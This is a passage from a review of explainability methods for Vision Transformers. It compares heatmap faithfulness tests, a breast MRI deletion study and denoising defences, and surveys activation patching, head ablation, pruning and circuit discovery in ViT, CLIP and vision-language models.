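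### Two explanations for one failure

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's pointing score was 0.55, below chance. *HiLRP*'s four authors also worked on the benchmark, but the two papers explain this result differently. *HiLRP* attributes it to the model's linear attention, a form without softmax that needs less computation. It says this leaves no spatial feature map at the end of the network for Grad-CAM to use. The benchmark reports a 7 by 7 map there, as in Swin.

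The benchmark is more convincing on this point, because its researchers checked the shape of the data and Grad-CAM needs some kind of grid to produce a heatmap. They suggest that linear attention spreads information so widely that the positions become too similar. Relative to the average, feature strength varied across positions about half as much as in Swin, but that comparison used only 20 images and doesn't establish the cause.

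The failure also appears in a test other than the pointing game. *HiLRP* reports that Grad-CAM's rank correlation with estimated Shapley values was 0.515 on Swin-T but 0.077 on EfficientViT-B2.

### How to remove a patch: a breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) tests how much the method of removing patches affects the result. The model classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It applies a DINOv3 ViT to each slice and combines the slices with another transformer. The paper reports deletion scores on 116 test scans for a random heatmap and six class-specific ones, including two versions of GMAR.

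With black masking, the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random heatmap scored 0.355. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans. A model that guesses evenly among three classes has a confidence of 0.333, so a few black patches apparently ruined the prediction wherever they were placed.

Attention masking instead blocks the chosen patches inside the attention computation, so the other tokens receive no information from them and no artificial pixels enter the model. The scores now separated clearly, with the random heatmap at 0.512 and the best two methods at 0.336. Attention masking still assumes that the model handles missing tokens normally, but it comes closer to removing only the patch's information.

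Poolpol and colleagues also asked whether comparisons between attention and gradient methods are fair. Raw attention can't distinguish the classes, so it is at a disadvantage when the test measures one class's confidence. They therefore made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by using the absolute values of the gradients and averaging the heatmaps over all three classes. The table gives deletion scores with attention masking. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both weight attention by class gradients, but only gradient attention rollout combines layers by rollout.

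| Heatmap | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Among the class-agnostic heatmaps, plain attention did about as well as the best gradient methods, including on insertion, where rollout scored 0.565, last-layer attention 0.562 and the best gradient method 0.568. So part of the usual advantage of gradients comes from information about which class to explain. Averaging to remove class information may also have damaged some methods, especially Grad-CAM, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim it is the best way to remove it.

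Using class information didn't improve every method. It didn't help GMAR, which fits its design, since GMAR's head weights ignore whether a gradient is positive or negative. HiResCAM did much worse than Grad-CAM, although it links gradients and patches more closely, which was meant to make it more faithful.

The classifier was right for only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that an explanation should reflect a model's reasoning however good the model is. But when a model's confidence is low, a deletion test can reduce it less, so small differences between methods are harder to detect. The study also covers only one task and one architecture, and it gives two different scores for class-specific GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445.

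Earlier medical studies partly agree. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout in four kinds of transformer, on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. Grad-CAM scored better on the deletion and insertion tests, and DINO with Grad-CAM had the best scores on both datasets. Poolpol and colleagues found the two methods much closer, and they cite Barekatain and Glocker when noting that medical researchers rarely use attention masking.

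*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compares attention maps with other heatmaps for polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone fractures and implants. It concludes that how useful attention maps are depends on the context, and that they don't consistently give the comprehensive insight that medical decisions require.

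### Does denoising make a heatmap faithful?

An attacker can greatly alter the heatmap by making barely visible changes to an image. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed a defence called denoised diffusion smoothing. It adds random noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) and passes the result to the ViT. Repeating this and averaging the heatmaps gives a more stable heatmap. Hu and colleagues called the result a "faithful Vision Transformer".

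Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the findings. They attacked images by changing each colour value by at most 8/255 and compared the resulting heatmaps with object outlines. The table shows the share of pixels that each heatmap correctly marked as object or background.

| Heatmap under attack | ViT | ViT with denoising | DeiT | DeiT with denoising |
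|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The replication broadly supports the claim that denoising makes heatmaps more robust, but the benefit depends on the method and the model. Denoising made the result worse for last-layer attention on DeiT, and in some cases denoising increased the running time more than tenfold. Kurek and colleagues had only an outdated version of the original code, and many of their baseline scores were lower than those Hu and colleagues had reported.

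Hu and colleagues' definition of a faithful ViT requires the most highlighted patches and the prediction to stay nearly the same whenever the image changes by less than a set amount. Kurek and colleagues' more basic objection is that this describes stability, so they would rather call the result a robust ViT. A heatmap that highlights the same patches in every image would perfectly meet the requirement on patches. Overlap with object outlines doesn't test faithfulness either, since it measures plausibility. Kurek and colleagues also found a counterexample to one of Hu and colleagues' original theorems and proved a corrected version.

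### Results that hold across tests

The most consistent finding is that class gradients can make attention a better guide to what the prediction depends on. They roughly doubled the SaCo score of last-layer attention. In the MRI study, gradient attention rollout scored 0.336 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 0.413 for plain rollout. *What Helps---and What Hurts* found the same pattern by comparing the removal of the most important patches first with the removal of the least important first, where a larger difference is better. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34 and two gradient-based methods 0.37 and 0.38.

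The gap was much wider on VOC photographs that contained objects of two classes. Rollout scored 0.15, while the three class-specific methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46. This comparison, which ImageNet's single-object photographs can't provide, supports the view that plain attention is a poor attribution in large part because it lacks class information. But the results for Grad-SAM and GMAR in the MRI study show that including gradients isn't enough.

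Plain attention still contains some information about what matters to the model's prediction. Last-layer attention and rollout beat random heatmaps on SaCo and on deletion with attention masking. It is less clear whether combining layers helps, since rollout was somewhat better than last-layer attention on SaCo but no better in the MRI study.

The evidence on Grad-CAM conflicts. It had the best pointing score on ViT-B/16 and shared the best deletion score in the MRI study, but it came last among the methods in the SaCo table. Differences in implementation may partly explain this. Wu and colleagues followed Chefer and colleagues' version, as did Kurek and colleagues, who found that Grad-CAM matched object outlines less well than rollout on an ordinary ViT. The two studies with good results applied Grad-CAM to the patch tokens' features. Running both versions on the same model, with SaCo and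 with attention masking, would show whether the disagreement comes from the versions or from the tests.

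## How can one find the heads and paths that the prediction depends on?

To find the heads and paths behind a prediction, one changes parts of the network and measures the effect on the output. A part lies on a causal path if changing it alters a later part, which in turn alters the output.

In the first section's example, a head in layer 4 copied information from the ear's token into the collar's token, and switching off that head would lower the "beagle" logit. To test whether this effect passes through the collar's token, a researcher can switch off the head again but hold that token at its original value. If the logit no longer falls, the effect passes through the collar's token.

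### Three ways to intervene

To ablate a head, researchers replace its output and let the later layers run as usual. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many images, or its output for another image. Suppose a head adds 6 points to the "beagle" logit for one photograph, 5 points on average over many images, and 2 points for a photograph of a cat. If we ignore any effect through later layers, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the logit by 6 points, using the average lowers it by 1, and using the output for the cat photograph lowers it by 4.

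| Replacement | Change in the logit | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | Everything the head adds, including what it adds for most images |
| Average output | −1 | What the head adds for this photograph in particular |
| Output for the cat | −4 | The difference between the two photographs |

Blocking attention leaves the head in place but stops chosen tokens from attending to chosen others. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, describes the usual procedure. The researchers set the attention score for each chosen pair of tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They then measure the relative change in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 counts as −25%.

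Blocking one attention connection also raises the remaining weights, because they still have to add up to 1. In the toy example from the first section, blocking patch B would raise the weight of patch A from 0.67 to 0.88. The class token would lose B's content and also receive more of A's.

The third intervention, activation patching, copies part of the network's internal state from one image to another:

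1. Run the model on a clean image and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a corrupted image, which lacks the evidence of interest, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted image again, but overwrite one vector with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two outputs this restores:

$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

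If the logit s is 9 for the clean image, 1 for the corrupted one and 5 after patching, Γ is 0.5.

### Following a count through the layers

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used activation patching on a ViT-B/32 they had trained to count black shapes. In their main example, the clean image contains two shapes, A and B, and the corrupted one contains only A. The model counts the shapes in both images correctly.

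In the early layers, copying B's token into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's token had the same effect, even though A appears in both images. By then, A's token evidently contained information about the rest of the image. In the final layers, only copying the class token changed the answer.

Huang and Chang also trained linear classifiers to predict the count from a single token. Classifiers trained on the class token were over 90% accurate by the middle layers, yet copying the class token at that depth didn't change the model's answer. Classifiers trained on the shapes' tokens reached the same accuracy only in the final layers, where copying those tokens no longer had any effect. A token can therefore contain information that the model doesn't use from that position.

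In an example with four shapes, copying the tokens of one or two shapes in the last three layers left the answer unchanged. A last-layer attention map that highlighted those shapes would show attention to tokens whose information about the count no longer affected the answer. The images were artificial, though, and patching in the middle layers often restored only part of the correct count.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied patching to CLIP with photographs, using random noise as the corruption. Over 100 pairs of images and descriptions, the correlation between Γ and how much a token's patch overlapped the box around the described object was only 0.062. They conclude that tokens with a strong effect often lie outside the object.

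Their measure of overlap makes this conclusion uncertain. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In their main example, a token with a Γ of 0.718 had an overlap of 0.049, so its patch could lie entirely inside the box. Several other influential tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence for the conclusion. Recording whether each patch lies inside the box would be a clearer test.

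### How many heads can a ViT lose?

Systematic head ablation began with text models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed heads from a translation model and from BERT. According to Kadem and Zheng's summary, most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little. They add that the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important.

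ViTs also have many dispensable heads. *SHViT* (2024) kept only the most important head in individual layers of a small DeiT model, without retraining. It found considerable redundancy in the later layers. Removing heads from an early layer, where many heads work much like convolutions, lowered accuracy more.

Some heads even make results worse. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder one at a time and tested the model on a retrieval task. The best single removal raised mean recall by 1.2%. That gain may partly reflect luck, since it is the best of 144 results, but removing all the harmful heads together also improved retrieval on several test subsets.

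A head can change its own layer's output considerably without changing the prediction much. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), removing one early head strongly affected the layer's output but barely affected the final predictions, because later heads did similar work. In the same study, removing only part of a head's attention at a time showed that one head in the first layer mattered for certain images mainly because the class token attended to itself, a weight that attention maps leave out.

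Pruning removes many heads and usually retrains the rest of the network. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for every head in DINOv2. At first, the method multiplies each head by a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to the number of heads to keep. Training then continues with only the highest-scoring heads. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B, which reached 84.1% with all 144 heads.

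| Heads kept | Retrained on labels | Retrained to imitate the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| 12 | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 36 | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| 48 | 79.7% | 82.0% |

The model lost only 3.5 points of accuracy with a sixth of its heads, but Książek and colleagues froze the attention heads and retrained the other parameters. As with the models trained without attention, the result therefore doesn't show that the original network didn't use the other 120 heads. With six heads, accuracy differed by 14 points between the two ways of retraining, so these figures depend heavily on how the model is retrained after the removal.

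They also report that some heads in the last layer resemble heads in much earlier layers, which would fit with redundancy. But they compared heads by the largest attention weight each gave to any patch in an image, so two heads count as similar if their largest weights rise and fall together across images, even if the heads attend to different patches.

### Distinct roles without dominant heads

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) asked whether a few heads account for most of a prediction. They used their method, CODEC, which applies Integrated Gradients, to estimate how much each number inside a layer raises or lowers the probability of the predicted class. An attention layer of ViT-B has 768 of these numbers, called channels, with 64 in each head.

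They added up the contributions within each head and measured how unevenly the twelve totals c were distributed, using the Hoyer index:

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{12}-\sum_h|c_h|\,/\sqrt{\sum_h c_h^2}}{\sqrt{12}-1}$$

The index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. If three heads contribute equally and nine contribute nothing, it is 0.70. For comparison, Melander and colleagues divided the 768 channels into twelve random groups. Real heads scored slightly higher than these groups, but the difference was well within the variation between images. Contributions were much more concentrated when measured by single channel, and the important channels were spread across heads. The researchers conclude that heads are minimally specialised.

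This result could still be consistent with the work on CLIP described earlier, which found heads for colour, shape and location. The Hoyer index measures how evenly heads share a prediction, not whether they contribute the same thing. If one head supplied a bird's colour, another its shape and so on, and each of the twelve added 0.02 to the probability of "cardinal", the index would be 0 even though every head had its own role. The result is therefore good evidence against a few heads dominating each layer, but weak evidence against heads having different roles.

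The CLIP labels describe what heads in the last four layers add directly to the image vector, while CODEC covers every layer and includes effects that pass through later layers. Several heads can also share a role.

Melander and colleagues tested this last possibility by using a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. In the deepest attention layers, removing the group most closely tied to a class lowered performance on that class more than on others. The effect was small, partly because removing a block's entire attention step lowered performance by only about 10%. Groups based on how active the channels were, rather than on their effect on the output, did little better than the baseline.

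### A Vision Transformer as a graph of features

If heads mix several roles, learned features may be easier to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) represents a ViT as a graph whose nodes are features, such as "green" or "round fruit". It finds them by training a sparse autoencoder on the tokens in each layer. For a given image, it averages each feature's activity over all tokens and then selects a circuit, meaning a small part of the graph that should account for the prediction:

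1. In the last layer, choose the k features that matter most to the class score.
2. In the layer before, choose the k features with the strongest effect on the class score through the features already chosen.
3. Repeat this back to the first layer.

The strength of the connection from feature u to a later feature d is estimated as

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

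where m is the class logit minus the average logit, and u′ is the median activity of u over the dataset. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to m, the strength is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. This approximates the effect of setting u to its median, counting only what passes through d.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained mainly features for green up to layer 5 and for round shapes from layer 6. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9.

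To check faithfulness, the researchers set features outside the circuit to their medians and measured how much of the class score remained. If the class score is 10 in the full model, 2 with every feature at its median, and 8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 75%. The table gives results for 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Test | ViT, chosen circuits | ViT, random circuits | CLIP, chosen circuits | CLIP, random circuits |
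|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score kept by the circuit alone | 94.1% | 30.2% | 82.3% | 27.0% |
| Score lost when the circuit is removed | 99.6% | 78.1% | 99.7% | 84.4% |
| Fall in later circuit features when earlier ones are removed | 54.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% | 31.1% |

In the first row, the chosen circuits clearly do better than random ones. The second row is less informative, because removing random features also eliminated most of the score. The third is the most direct test of paths, since it measures whether earlier features in the circuit influence later ones, and there the advantage over random circuits is smaller. The published diagrams show only three features per layer, so the averages in the table don't measure how faithful those diagrams are.

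A practical test supports the method. The circuit for "freight car" included a graffiti feature, because ImageNet's freight cars are often covered in graffiti. After the researchers removed misleading features like this for seven classes, the model was better at distinguishing real examples from images with only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

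The graph shows little about attention itself because it connects features in neighbouring layers without identifying which head carried the information, and averaging over tokens removes their positions in the image.

### Circuits of heads and MLPs

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, keep heads and MLPs as the nodes. A connection stands for what one node adds to another's input. For each photograph, they use a corrupted copy in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. Their method, Vi-CD, tests the connections one after another by replacing each one's value with its value from the corrupted copy. If this hardly changes the class score, the connection keeps the corrupted value. The connections that keep their original values form the circuit.

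In a supervised ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on images of the target class. High accuracy on zebra images doesn't show that a "zebra" circuit would reject a horse. Because both versions of a photograph share the same background, connections that carry evidence from the background appear unnecessary. Żukowska and colleagues wanted circuits for objects, but if a classifier recognises ships by the water, such a circuit would leave out the evidence the classifier uses.

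They also used circuits to reduce CLIP's tendency to follow misleading words written on an image. Suppressing the signal of the writing along the circuit they had found for it cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same with random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect, which is strong evidence that the circuit carried the misleading information.

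Different samples of images from one class gave different circuits, which shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that several routes can produce the same prediction. The search may add to the variation. If either of two connections is enough for the prediction, removing the first makes the second indispensable, so the order of testing determines which one stays.

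### When removing a head changes nothing

Suppose two heads each send a signal of 4, and a later step outputs the larger of the two. Removing either head leaves the output at 4, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testing one head at a time therefore misses both, as covering one eye at a time did in the earlier example.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such cases are common in neural networks and that ablation systematically misses them. It also describes backup parts, which take over only after another part is removed. Removing a backup alone has no effect, so researchers can find it only by first removing the part it replaces.

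Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that single-head ablation missed information distributed across heads. They asked models to name the main object in a photograph. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the logit. The heads they studied are in the language model, where information passes from image tokens to text tokens, not in the Vision Transformer that encodes the image.

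Kim and colleagues therefore removed many groups of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the logit from which heads are intact. In the example with two heads, the output is 4 unless both are missing. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each head a score of 2, so it detects both. But it predicts an output of 5 with both heads and 3 with either one, so it can't represent the fact that either head alone is enough. On the real models, the linear fit explained over 77% of the variance on average. They also had to remove far more heads to destroy the answer than they had to keep to preserve it, and this gap grew with model size.

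Blocking attention in several neighbouring layers at once reduces the chance that information takes another route. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this in LLaVA 1.5. Preventing the final text token from attending to the object's tokens harmed the model's predictions most when the blocking was applied in the middle to late layers of the language model.

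An intervention inside the network can change the output simply because it creates a state unlike anything in training, as black squares can in a deletion test. Kim and colleagues used averages instead of zeros to reduce this risk, but an average can be unusual too. If a head's output points one way for half of all images and the opposite way for the rest, the average is close to zero, unlike the output for any of those images.

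A vector from another real image is realistic, but may not fit the tokens around it. The result also depends on which image supplies the vector. Replacing a head's output for one beagle with its output for another might change almost nothing, even if the head is essential for telling beagles from cats. The kind of corruption also matters. When Kumar S and colleagues extended their test to larger models, the correlation for LLaVA-NeXT was 0.042 with noise from a diffusion process and −0.022 with blur. An effect that appears with several replacements and kinds of corruption is therefore better evidence than a large effect with only one.
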